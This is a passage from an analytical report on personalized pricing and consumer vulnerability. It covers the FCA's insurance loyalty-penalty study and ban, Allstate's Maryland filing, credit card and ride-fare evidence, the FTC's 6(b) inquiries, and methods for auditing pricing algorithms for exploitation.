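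How long a customer had stayed mattered most. Compared with a new customer, someone who had stayed more than ten years had a margin 32 points higher on home insurance and 24 points higher on motor insurance, after allowing for the other variables. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), the study's final report, expresses the loyalty penalty in pounds for a customer of typical risk:

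| Insurance | New customer | Customer of more than five years | Loyalty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | £85 (30%) |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | £108 (83%) |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | £122 (74%) |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | £82 (146%) |

Most of the insurers also used retention models, which estimate how many customers will stay after a given price rise, and set margins accordingly. Insurers can't directly see whether someone will shop around, so they use proxies. According to the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report* (2020), a technical annex, these include how far in advance people look for a policy and whether their mortgage lender referred them. The first two of the four claims, that prices differ and that they differ because of who the buyer is, are well established here because the FCA had the prices, the expected claims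 and the insurers' explanations of their models.

### Were the loyal customers vulnerable?

Whether prices track vulnerability depends on the type of vulnerability. The FCA's first test, which used postcodes, found that margins on home insurance were three percentage points higher for customers in communities that official statistics call "hard-pressed" than for other customers. When the FCA added expected claims to the regression, the gap fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant. In motor insurance, the same change raised the gap from one point, which was not significant, to two points, which was. Both changes would make sense if people in poorer areas have cheaper homes to insure but more expensive car claims. Each estimate used more than four million records, so the choice of cost variable mattered more than the sample size.

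The FCA then surveyed customers and linked their answers to their policies, which gave it margins for 2,371 home and 5,108 motor customers. The average margin was 44% for home customers with little ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock and 42% for those with low financial capability, compared with 31% for all home customers. The corresponding motor figures were 26%, 29% and 22%. These are simple averages, so the differences may partly reflect age or time with the insurer.

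However, the FCA found that none of its four drivers of vulnerability (poor health, a recent upheaval such as bereavement, low resilience and low capability) was consistently more common among the customers with the highest margins. This comparison had little statistical power, because only 103 home customers in the linked sample met the strictest definition of paying high margins. In a group that small, a trait that 10% of all customers have would need to reach about 16% to stand out from chance.

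The FCA reported that one in three people who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability. That figure is hard to interpret without the share among people who did not pay high prices.

The evidence is stronger that high-margin customers were less able to compare offers. About 30% of high-margin home customers rated their knowledge of insurance as low, compared with 21% of all home customers. Up to 35% said they lacked the time or energy to shop around, compared with 17%. The FCA concluded that firms earned more from people who did not know how the market worked, and that these people were an easy target because they saw no reason to look elsewhere. The study therefore supports the third claim for lack of knowledge, but its support for financial distress is mixed and limited to home insurance. Some loyal customers were content to stay, and more than 60% of high-margin home customers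 preferred a brand they knew to switching for the best deal.

The FCA estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. That average is only one possible benchmark. Insurers often sold to new customers below cost and recovered the loss at renewal, and the FCA found no evidence of excessive profits overall. Some of the £1.2 billion therefore paid for other customers' discounts, and some people who paid high margins in 2018 may have received discounts in earlier years.

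### What happened after the ban

Since 1 January 2022, British home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. The rule still allows personalized pricing, so an insurer may charge more to people it expects to be less sensitive to price, as long as it treats new and renewing customers alike.

Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, evaluated the ban using records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers for 2019 to early 2024. Existing home customers paid £95.38 more on average than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more after it. The gap narrowed almost entirely because new customers' average price rose from £176.64 to £222.36, while existing customers' average price stayed near £272 despite high inflation.

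In motor insurance, the gap between new and existing customers moved the other way, and the evaluation counts this as a success too. New customers paid about £21 more than existing ones before the ban and about £109 more after it. Long-standing customers are usually safer drivers, so the nearly equal prices before the ban hid a higher margin on them. An auditor who looked only at premiums would have found no loyalty penalty before the ban and might have blamed the ban for creating a penalty on new customers.

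The economists compared groups of policies according to how steeply their margins had risen with each year of loyalty before 2022. The steeper the rise, the more the ban should have changed their prices. They used this approach because the ban applied to every insurer, which left no unaffected group, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the ban's effect from those of inflation or the pandemic. The method, called difference-in-differences with a continuous treatment, assumes that without the ban, prices in all the groups would have moved in parallel, as they had before it.

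The economists found that the ban cut motor premiums by an average of £6.63, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save drivers about £1.6 billion. The FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and £4.2 billion in total. In home insurance, where the loyalty penalty had been larger in percentage terms, the economists found no significant effect on average prices.

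Chan and colleagues could not tell which customers had gained, because the records cover policies and not people's circumstances. Those who gained may include vulnerable people who couldn't shop around and rich people who hadn't bothered to, while those who lost may include poor people who had switched every year to get the cheapest deal. The fourth claim, that vulnerable people lose, therefore remains unproven, even though the FCA could measure the effect of removing the practice.

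The evaluation also describes ways around the rule. In "brand cycling", an insurer attracts customers to a cheap brand, raises that brand's price for new and old customers alike, and starts again with another brand. Each brand complies on its own, so an auditor would have to pool data from all of an insurer's brands to find a remaining loyalty penalty.

### Allstate's plan for Maryland drivers

In the United States, a single regulatory filing gave outsiders a similar view of one company. In 2013 the insurer Allstate told Maryland that, according to a new risk model, it was charging nearly all its drivers there the wrong price. It proposed a gradual move to the new prices that depended partly on a retention model. The state asked for more detail, and Allstate supplied three prices for each of 92,792 policies: the current price, the price based on the risk model, and the price Allstate proposed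 to charge.

This makes the cost adjustment unusually clean, because the insurer did it itself. The Markup (2020), an American news organization that investigates technology, analysed the records with Consumer Reports and sorted the customers into three groups:

- **Small cuts.** About 53% of customers were paying too much by Allstate's own estimate. Half of them were due a cut of at least $150 per six months, but the median cut on offer was $1.92. No one would have received a cut of more than half a percent.
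- **Small increases.** About 45% were due an increase and would have had one of at most about 5%.
- **Large increases.** About 2% would have had an increase of 9.5% to 20%. All of them were already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months.

Two 32-year-old men in the same county show the difference between the last two groups. Both needed an increase of about 22% to reach the price for their risk. The one paying $814 would have received a 4.8% increase, and the one paying $2,617 a 20% increase. Allstate's model had dozens of inputs, but The Markup predicted the right group for 99.7% of held-back policies with a decision tree three questions deep. The most important factor was how much a customer already paid.

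The Markup called this a "suckers list" of big spenders. The label fits the first group better than the third. The man with the 20% increase would still have paid slightly less than Allstate's estimate for his risk, and the plan was unfair to him only because it treated a similar driver more generously. Customers whose cuts Allstate withheld were the ones paying more than their risk justified, at a total cost of more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

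Maryland rejected Allstate's plan in May 2014 because it failed to limit increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". Allstate insists that it withdrew the filing, but the state says it did so only after the state had sent the rejection. The company also called the analysis "inaccurate and misleading" because it never used the plan, though it did not specifically dispute the statistics. It told regulators that gradual changes spare customers a shock and that its increases and cuts balance out overall.

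That defence explains part of the pattern, because an insurer that limits increases for some customers has to recover the money elsewhere, and it can do so by withholding cuts from others. But the defence doesn't explain why one man's limit should be 5% and the other's 20%. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, objected that Allstate wanted to charge more to people who were unlikely to leave, which has nothing to do with cost.

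The filing shows that the company planned to vary prices by customer characteristics as well as risk, but it doesn't show that those prices tracked a vulnerability. Drivers aged 63 and over would have missed out on price cuts more often than others, mainly because more of them (71%) were due one. Large increases were more common in postal areas where over 75% of residents were not white, but the filing didn't include race or income, so it is unclear whether the individuals affected were poor or belonged to a minority. The loss is also hypothetical in Maryland, and its size depends on the benchmark. On average, the overcharged customers would have paid about $216 more than the price for their risk, but a couple of dollars less than their existing premiums.

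Allstate's documents mentioned retention models in at least ten other states in 2020. In a later California case about prices people had actually paid, an actuary working for the campaign group Consumer Watchdog estimated that Allstate had overcharged drivers by about $1 billion, and alleged that the company knew these customers were less sensitive to price. The two sides agreed to mediation in early 2022, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

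### Credit card offers with delayed fees

A credit card's price is spread over many terms, some of which cost the customer nothing until something goes wrong. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, studied more than 1.3 million offers that card companies sent to American households. Agarwal (2017), in discussion slides of the same title, explains that the offers came from a representative panel of households between 1999 and 2011, with data on each household's demographics. Ru and Schoar used text recognition to extract the interest rates and fees, and also recorded design features such as photos, colour and font size.

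The 2016 version of *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* reports that less educated households received offers with lower introductory rates but higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Cards that reward spending with air miles went mainly to the most educated households and relied much less on such fees. Ru and Schoar also found that card companies hid the costly terms in small type, complicated language or places readers would overlook. As the models of naive customers predict, offers that hid more of these terms and relied on delayed fees went more often to less educated people.

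Risk is the obvious alternative explanation, since less educated borrowers may be more likely to default. Ru and Schoar tested it using changes in unemployment insurance. When a state raises unemployment benefits, people who lose their jobs are more likely to keep repaying, so lending to them becomes safer. If late fees and hidden terms existed to cover risk, card companies should have relied on them less when benefits rose, but Ru and Schoar found that the companies relied on them more. This makes sense if a company profits from customers who forget a payment but loses money on those who can't pay at all.

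This is the best evidence in these records for the third claim. The researchers had education data for each household rather than for its area, and they tested the main cost explanation. But education is only a proxy for the ability to judge an offer, and a company could have reached these households through another variable correlated with education. The data cover only offers, so they don't show who accepted a card or paid a late fee. A careful customer could have come out ahead by using the low introductory rate, so the fourth claim doesn't follow. Most of the offers predate the Credit CARD Act of 2009, a US law that restricted late and over-limit fees.

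Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025), in *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, used data from a major American credit bureau to study credit cards issued in partnership with retailers. These cards held 17% of balances but accounted for 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. A shortage of cash could not fully explain the difference. At several large retailers, income from card partnerships exceeded the company's total operating income.

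Retail cards had about four times as many missed payments per dollar owed as other cards. Part of that gap may arise because people owe small sums on retail cards, so the same total debt is spread over more cards and due dates. The study is evidence that forgetfulness costs customers money and that retailers profit from it, but not that prices are personalized, because a cashier may offer every customer the same card on the same terms.

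### Ride fares by neighbourhood in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and fares, which gives researchers far more data than any test with volunteers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used to study discrimination by algorithms, puts the total at about 200 million trips since November 2018. To protect passengers' privacy, the city rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes and gives locations by census tract, a small statistical area, or by a larger area when few people made a similar trip.

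In 2021, Pandey and Caliskan matched these trip records to census data and reported higher fares in neighbourhoods with more poverty and larger non-white populations. The records contain no information about the passengers, who may be residents or visitors.

A gap between neighbourhoods could also have an ordinary cause, such as trip length. Suppose every ride costs $3 plus $1 a mile. A two-mile ride then costs $2.50 a mile, and a ten-mile ride costs $1.30. If people in poorer areas take the shorter rides, perhaps to the nearest train station, they will pay nearly twice as much per mile even though everyone faces the same tariff. Comparing trips of equal length removes this problem, but not the effect of driver supply, which can change within the 15-minute intervals to which the city rounds trip times.

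The Chicago records show that prices differ between places, but not that they depend on facts about the buyer, unless location counts as one. An app that stored nothing about its passengers could produce the same pattern through dynamic pricing. Residents of a poor neighbourhood with few drivers might still be worse off, and a city might want to act, but removing personal data from the pricing system would not help them.

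### A gambler's data

The English case *RTM v Bonne Terre* centres on the records of one man, a recovering gambling addict whom the courts call RTM. He played mostly on platforms run by Sky Betting and Gaming. The Court of Appeal's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* summarizes his claim that the company unlawfully profiled his gambling and sent him personalized marketing that fuelled his addiction. The company denies wrongdoing. RTM described his gambling as "compulsive, out of control and destructive", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *RTM v Bonne Terre*.

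In January 2025 the High Court ruled that RTM had not validly consented to the company's cookies, its use of his data or its marketing. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026. *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling*, by the law firm CMS, explains that consent depends on what a person does and communicates, not on their state of mind. The case now goes back to the High Court, according to SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026) adds that side remarks by the appeal judges may have opened another line of argument against companies.

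Neither ruling decided whether the company had singled RTM out because he was vulnerable. The marketing was personal, which supports a version of the second claim for offers instead of prices. To test the third, an auditor would need the records of many other customers, and would face a problem that doesn't arise in insurance, because compulsive gamblers and merely enthusiastic ones both play often and deposit large sums. Comparing only customers who spend the same amount may remove the behaviour that marks the addiction. Signs that spending doesn't capture would work better, such as cancelled withdrawals, failed deposits or repeated attempts to close an account.

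The fourth claim also needs a different measure in gambling. A free £10 bet is a discount, so a price record would show the customer who received it as £10 better off. But if the bet leads a man who had stopped gambling to lose £500 that night, he is £490 worse off, which only his later betting record would show.

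## What can the FTC's inquiries reveal?

The FCA could measure British insurers' margins because it had the power to demand their records. In the United States, the FTC has used a similar power twice to study personalized pricing. In July 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice, and in October 2026 it sent them to nine companies that sell to the public. Recipients must file a sworn report, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the orders.

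### What an order can obtain

An FTC order can reveal whether a hotel site learns of customers' visits to loan sites, which a tester can't find out by sending it fake accounts. In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2024), the FTC asked each supplier for a complete data map listing every data field a tool uses. For each field, the company had to state who provides it and what the tool does when it is missing. The FTC also asked for technical documents showing how the tool sorts customers or sets prices, how the company tests its models and how often it retrains them.

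Client records are just as hard for outsiders to get. The FTC asked for a list of each tool's business customers, the contracts with the ten largest, and any limits those contracts put on the tool's use. It also asked which firms in the same industry use the same tool or data. An auditor could use that answer to check whether two ride apps that quote the same high fare share a supplier.

The FTC ordered companies to hand over every analysis of a tool's actual or projected effects on clients' prices, sales and revenue, and on the consumers the tool targets. It counted coupons, discounts and personalized deals as prices. The order covered the three years from July 2021.

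A company document can reveal the purpose of a pricing practice and the extra sales it brings, which the volunteer tests by Consumer Reports and its partners could not show. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) quote a letter in which Instacart told Costco about "smart rounding", which means setting some prices according to how sensitive shoppers are to the price of each item. Instacart wrote that this had brought some large grocers millions of dollars a year in extra sales. The letter describes differences between items, not between people, so it is consistent with Instacart's claim that it did not use personal data.

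The 2024 order still left a large gap in the evidence needed to audit exploitation, because the FTC did not ask for records of what individual consumers paid. It asked for the names of data fields and any studies of effects, and it told companies not to send sensitive personal information before discussing it with the agency. The suppliers also had to answer from information they already held, and they could report only their own understanding of how clients used the tools.

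### The first study

In January 2025, FTC staff published summaries of what they had learned from six of the eight companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics. The six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, department stores and car rental companies. Some clients were directly relevant to consumer vulnerability, including online casinos, sports betting companies and marketplaces that lease goods to people who have difficulty buying on credit.

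The staff sorted the tools into three types. Price targeting tools combine data on customers and market conditions to recommend prices for a group of stores or a single buyer. Segmentation tools group customers by their behavior or likely purchases. Ranking tools change which products a customer sees first. A company can combine these tools, for example by using a customer's segment to reorder that customer's search results.

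The data came from three main sources:

- **Direct observation.** Tools can record a shopper's device, browser, language setting and internet address, how far down a page the shopper scrolls, and how much of a video they watch.
- **Inference.** A company might treat sorting products from cheapest to dearest as a sign of financial sensitivity, or an abandoned basket as a clue to the shopper's emotional state.
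- **Other companies.** Clients can add data from loyalty schemes, booking systems, customer support platforms and data brokers.

Some tools merge a customer's data into one profile linked to a cookie or an email address. Clients often supplied the customer data themselves, and a few used several suppliers. A supplier may therefore know how its own tool works but not how the client sets the final price. Some suppliers also objected that their tools were not designed or used to set individual prices.

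### The invented examples

The best-known parts of the summaries are hypothetical examples. In one, a company profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. Several of the examples involve a vulnerability that a seller could exploit.

| Invented customer | Signal | What the company might do or infer | Closest vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
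| Rushed parent | Chooses fast delivery for infant formula | Infers that the parent is less price sensitive | Urgency |
| Flooded homeowner | Lives in an area that is flooding | Promotes stress-relief supplements | Urgency |
| First-time car buyer | Explores models and finance on a dealership's kiosk | Infers that the buyer is less savvy and promotes particular loan rates and maintenance products | Cognitive limits |
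| Hesitant gambler | Moves the cursor towards the button that closes the page | Shows a pop-up of popular sporting events | Cognitive limits |

Neither the new parent nor any of these four customers pays more than someone else for the same product. The thermometer example is price steering, and the gambling example is advertising. The staff did include an example of different prices, in which a pharmacy withholds a discount from regular customers because they will probably buy anyway. A ride company would have the same reason to withhold vouchers from stranded passengers.

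FTC officials said they used only hypothetical examples because they are banned from revealing companies' trade secrets. The ban explains why the summaries name no client, but the staff could still have reported how many of the 250 clients set prices for individuals, if they knew.

The invented examples soon began to look like findings. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices, though the staff gave no figure for how many did so. In August 2026 TechSpot reported that the agency had found companies could charge more to shoppers who seem unfamiliar with a market, such as new parents and first-time car buyers. Both examples come from the invented stories. In 2026 a witness repeated to the Senate the claim that a shopper who chooses rushed delivery may be profiled as less price sensitive, which matches the invented story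 about infant formula.

### Revenue gains without prices

In the summaries, several suppliers said that their tools supported revenue growth of 2% to 5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1% to 4%. These figures came from company documents and marketing materials, and suppliers have a reason to quote their best results. Some suppliers measured the effect across all transactions and others per average customer, so the figures are not directly comparable.

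Even an accurate figure for the increase in revenue would not show who paid more. Suppose a shop sells 100 baby thermometers at $50 each and takes in $5,000. A pricing tool then raises its revenue by 3%, to $5,150. The shop could have charged ten hurried parents $65 each, so that together they paid $150 more. Or it could have kept the price at $50 for its existing customers and sold five more thermometers at $30 to parents who would not otherwise have bought one, in which case nobody paid more.

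The margin figures have the same problem. A tool can raise a margin by raising prices or by cutting costs, for example by automating work that staff used to do. The suppliers listed both among their tools' benefits.

FTC staff wrote that their work on "more definitive impacts to prices or market participants" was still under way. The study shows that companies sell tools that can vary offers by person and that many sellers buy from those companies. It does not establish any of the four claims about any particular seller, not even that prices differ, because the summaries contain no recorded prices.

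### The dissent

The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to let the staff publish. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against, although both had supported the study. When it began, Ferguson argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that Congress and the public should know whether companies use private data to affect what people pay. He objected only to the name "surveillance pricing", which he thought presupposed the wrongdoing that the FTC was issuing the orders to look for.

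Six months later, Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the staff had published "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". He pointed out that the staff had not yet established the effect on prices, which he called the study's motivating principle. He also thought that early publication could make companies less willing to cooperate, and accused the Democratic majority of rushing to publish before President Trump took office.

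On the evidence, Ferguson was right. The staff replied that technology changes quickly and that early findings help other researchers, much as scientists share drafts before publication. That is a fair reason to publish a list of tools and data types, but a weaker one to publish invented customers, whom readers could easily mistake for real ones, as some did.

Ferguson's record on completing the study is not much better. Soon after he became chair, BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reported that he had promised a complete final report. In February 2026 the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) and other groups were still urging the FTC to finish. He later closed the study and said he would not release the full findings, according to Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026). The FTC now says it "learned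 nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the suppliers. Outsiders can't check this, because the contracts and effects studies the FTC demanded remain unpublished.

### Asking the sellers

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a new study and sent orders to JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The agency wants to know whether prices for tickets, rides, deliveries or other products vary between people because of loyalty scheme membership or an analysis of personal data. It has asked companies to document the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use. For ride and delivery companies, the study also covers workers' pay, including whether a driver's history of accepting offers affects the next offer. A company that learned which drivers accept low offers could exploit drivers' urgency or financial distress as well as customers'.

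Sellers can answer questions that suppliers can't. Uber knows which fare it showed each rider, what it knew about that rider at the time and whether the rider booked. A seller also decides whether to follow a tool's recommendation. ZipRecruiter's managers, for example, capped prices at $499. If a supplier's model recommended $600 to a seller with that cap, only the seller's records would show what the customer paid.

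The change also has drawbacks. The first study reached suppliers serving at least 250 clients, while the second covers nine companies in four industries. None of the nine is primarily a lender, a casino or a lease-to-own marketplace. The first study found such businesses, whose customers are more likely to be in financial distress, among the suppliers' clients. Two competitors may also be using the same supplier's predictions without knowing it, which could be easier to discover by studying the supplier.

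The companies have 45 days to respond after receiving an order, so the first deadline falls no earlier than 12 December 2026. James reports that the FTC has given no timetable for publishing its findings.

### What the companies say

Some of the nine companies have responded publicly. The Associated Press story *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) quotes Delta as saying it has never used, is not testing and does not plan any fare product that targets customers with individual offers based on personal data. JetBlue said it doesn't use personal information or browsing history to set individual prices. Walmart's chief executive had said in September that the company doesn't set prices by income, shopping history or willingness to pay. Instacart repeated its earlier denial and added that it bases its workers' pay on job details such as distance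 and the number of items, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026).

Target makes a narrower claim, that it doesn't use personal information to *raise* prices based on who customers are, where they live or when they shop. This doesn't rule out giving discounts to only some customers. House Energy and Commerce Democrats point out that Target's website carries the notice that New York requires when an algorithm has set a price using personal data. The claim and the notice could both be true if Target uses the data only to lower prices, but shoppers can't tell from them whether it does.

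The FTC could use an order to test these denials in a way that a journalist can't. In April 2026 a post on X about a $230 jump in a JetBlue fare led to accusations of surveillance pricing, which the National Consumers League (2026) took up in a letter. The group also collected travellers' reports from October 2024, when Hurricane Milton was approaching Florida and one fare reportedly went from $83 to $850. Airline records would show whether everyone who searched at the same time got the higher fare. If they did, the airline was using dynamic pricing, even if the passengers were desperate.

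### Congress and the states

The House Oversight Committee opened its own inquiry in March 2026 and wrote to companies including Lyft. In September its chairman, James Comer, said in *Comer Continues Investigation into Surveillance Pricing Practices* that several of these companies owned patents on technology for tracking consumer behaviour. The statement does not include any company's answers. Comer also asked the FTC to brief the committee on the enforcement policy the agency had proposed in August 2026.

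Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked more specific questions. He wrote to 25 companies in May 2026 and sent a further letter with 19 questions in August. He asked them to list every piece of customer data that informs prices, and his definition of such data names income, race, battery percentage and type of device. He also asked:

- whether companies sort customers by income or by their behaviour on an app;
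- whether there is an upper limit on the price an algorithm can set for a customer, and who reviews its prices;
- what pricing tests the companies have run or plan to run;
- what effect the use of customer data has had on revenue.

Pallone's questions about battery level and income are closer to an audit for vulnerability than anything in the 2024 order, in which the FTC named no signal of urgency or distress. But he was in the minority party when he asked them and could not compel anyone to answer.

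In January 2026 New York's attorney general also asked Instacart to explain its algorithmic pricing, a few weeks after Reuters reported that the FTC had opened a separate investigation of the company's pricing tool. Instacart has since publicly described its tests as random, but its statements don't include the assignment records that would prove it.

### Which records would an inquiry need?

A list of inputs would not be enough to reveal exploitation. The ride company discussed earlier had a system that charged repeat app openers $60 after the trains had stopped. Its data map would include a count of app openings but no field showing whether a rider was stranded, so an investigator reading the list would probably see nothing wrong.

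For any of the three vulnerabilities, an inquiry would need:

1. a log of every offer, with the exact time, list price, discount, fees and final price, including offers that the customer refused;
2. the data and the version of the model that the system used for each offer;
3. the random group, if any, to which a price test assigned the customer;
4. the expected cost of serving that customer, separate from any prediction of whether they would buy;
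5. any cap or manual change between the model's recommendation and the price;
6. internal estimates of what the company would earn without personal data.

An audit for exploitation would also need evidence of each customer's situation and of what happened after the sale. The last column shows the closest information the FTC requested from suppliers in 2024.

| Vulnerability | Records of the situation | Records of what happened | Nearest request in 2024 |
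|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Time between search and departure, repeat searches, battery level, seats or drivers available | Whether the customer bought, and what others paid for the same trip at that moment | Names of data fields, without the values |
| Cognitive limits | Typing errors, help-line calls, whether the customer had bought such a product before | Fees later disputed, add-ons cancelled, how much the customer used the product | Segment categories, and existing studies of effects on targeted consumers |
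| Financial distress | Failed payments, credit data bought from others, sorting by lowest price | Late fees, missed repayments, and essential purchases abandoned because of price | Names of data suppliers and copies of data-sharing agreements |

The public descriptions of the 2026 orders mention inputs, tools and procedures, which overlap with the second and fifth items on the list, but not a log of individual offers. The FTC will need something like one, or it will have to rely on the companies' own analyses to decide whether prices vary from person to person.

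Such a log would make much smaller markups detectable because it would cover many more shoppers. If one shopper in 20 was vulnerable, the smallest markup the Instacart test could reliably detect with its 193 shoppers was about 2.3%. With a million shoppers and the same noise, the smallest detectable markup would be about 0.03%, or 3 cents on an $86 basket.

That calculation requires knowing which shoppers are vulnerable. Companies have good records of failed payments and late searches, but they rarely know that a customer has dementia or has just lost a husband. The FTC can order companies to hand over the information they have, but that usually won't include these facts. The FCA got around this problem by surveying insurance customers and linking their answers to their policies. The FTC could do something similar with a random sample of Uber riders or Walmart shoppers, though it would need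 their consent and would probably miss some of the people in the worst difficulty.

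## How could an auditor with inside access test for exploitation?

An order from the FTC can make a company hand over its records, but somebody still has to work out from them whether vulnerable people pay more. That person might be a regulator's economist, a specialist hired by the company or a member of its staff. Unlike a tester with fake accounts, this auditor can rerun the system's decisions about real customers and find out what happened to them later. An audit could have five steps:

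1. Split each price into cost, market conditions and a personal part.
2. Change one fact about the customer, rerun the decision and see whether the price moves.
3. Remove a suspect input, retrain the model and check whether other inputs restore the effect.
4. Use the company's own random price tests to find out who responds weakly to price, and collect other data to find out why.
5. Follow buyers after the sale through refunds, complaints, missed payments and regret.

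### Splitting the price

Suppose a ride costs a company $20 to provide. The app starts from a fare of $40, multiplies it by 1.2 because few drivers are working, and multiplies the result by 1.25 because of the rider's data. The rider sees a fare of $60, but would have seen $48 without the last multiplier. Her fare therefore consists of $20 in cost, a $28 markup that everyone pays at that moment, and a personal part of $12. On a quieter night, the same personal multiplier would have added only $10, so the auditor should calculate the personal part using the market conditions at the time of the rider's request.

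Because most models don't have a personal multiplier that an auditor can switch off, the auditor can estimate the fare without personalization by having the model price the same trip at the same moment for 1,000 random riders and averaging the results. A new account's fare is a worse baseline, because new customers often get discounts that would make the personalized part of other riders' fares look too large.

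A company can make the personal part of a price look smaller by attributing some of it to other factors. It might overstate the cost of serving stranded riders, or measure "local demand" so narrowly that it describes one person outside a closed station. To detect this, the auditor can compare the stated costs with payments to drivers and count how many riders each demand estimate covers.

Checking the cost estimates alone isn't enough. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites research showing that a company can start from a fair cost model and still end up with unfair prices, because later setting the most profitable price can undo the fairness. The paper therefore tests the prices customers face.

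### Removing the battery reading

The airport example shows how the second and third steps can give opposite answers. After midnight, 360 of every 1,000 passengers are stranded. The app records which passengers have opened it at least three times in ten minutes (300 of the stranded and 200 of the others) and now also which have a low phone battery (270 of the stranded and 160 of the others). Among stranded passengers, and among the others, battery level is unrelated to how many times they have opened the app.

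The system uses a random price test to learn which of its three fares is most profitable for each group. It charges $60 to passengers with a low battery and many openings, $50 to those with only one of these signals, and $40 to everyone else.

The auditor reruns the fares with every battery set to fully charged. The fare drops by $10 for each passenger whose battery was low, and the average fare quoted to stranded passengers falls from $55.83 to $48.33. Battery level clearly affects the price, so the company agrees to delete it.

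But then the company retrains the model. Using only the number of openings, the system sets the same fares as in the earlier version of the example, $60 for repeat openers and $40 for everyone else.

| System | Average fare quoted to stranded passengers | Average fare quoted to others | Profit per 1,000 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses battery and openings | $55.83 | $45.63 | $17,715 |
| Same model, all batteries set to charged | $48.33 | $43.13 | $16,620 |
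| Battery removed, model retrained | $56.67 | $46.25 | $17,220 |
| Both removed, model retrained | $50.00 | $50.00 | $16,440 |

Deleting the battery reading raises the average fare for stranded passengers by 84 cents. Some passengers with a charged phone and many openings now pay $10 more, and they outnumber the passengers with a low battery and few openings who now pay $10 less. The company's profit falls by less than 3%.

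The same thing can happen in lending. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, simulated a lender that uses machine learning on real mortgage applications to predict defaults and price loans. Excluding characteristics such as race did not stop the model from getting the same information from other inputs, and Gillis argues that exclusion can even widen the gaps between groups. She wants regulators to test a system's prices instead of restricting its inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls simply deleting sensitive inputs "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as ineffective because other inputs can carry the same information.

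An auditor who stopped after the second step would have reported a $7.50 saving that stranded passengers never received. The second step is still useful because it shows how the current system uses each fact. The third step predicts what banning the use of that fact would achieve.

Retraining gives a clear result only if the auditor can remove one attribute at a time. Some models condense a customer's whole history into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains that removing an entire embedding changes many attributes at once, so the auditor can't tell which of them mattered.

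### Is an input a proxy?

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy if it predicts an outcome only because it is associated with a particular group. To apply this to the airport example, the auditor needs the results of the price test and a survey asking passengers whether they had another way home. At $60, 54% of repeat openers book, compared with 23% of everyone else. But 80% of stranded passengers and 15% of the rest book, however often they opened the app. The number of openings therefore predicts bookings only because stranded passengers tend to open the app more often.

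Real inputs are rarely pure proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* separates simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are inputs that reveal group membership only in combination. It proposes adjusting a simple proxy to weaken its link to the group, so a company can keep the useful part of the input.

A common test for proxies regresses price on permitted factors such as driving record, then repeats the regression with the protected trait added. If the coefficient on a permitted factor changes noticeably, that factor was partly standing in for the trait. Huang and Hooker found a mistake in how auditors usually judge whether the change is larger than chance would produce. The usual formula assumes that prices contain random noise, but a pricing algorithm normally gives the same customer the same price every time. The formula also overstates the uncertainty because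 it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices.

Huang and Hooker applied both versions to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of them. The corrected one found a statistically significant change for all 34, and for 16 the change was also large enough to matter. In a separate test, every insurer charged $34 to $158 a year more in postcodes with large minority populations than in white postcodes with comparable risk. The data describe postcodes, and the researchers had to estimate race, so the results are better evidence about the formulas than about any one insurer.

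This test would find nothing in the airport example. After retraining, the number of openings determines the fare exactly. If an auditor includes that number among the permitted factors, adding whether a passenger was stranded changes nothing. The auditor should also compare the average fares of stranded and other passengers without controlling for the number of openings, which reveals the gap of about $10.

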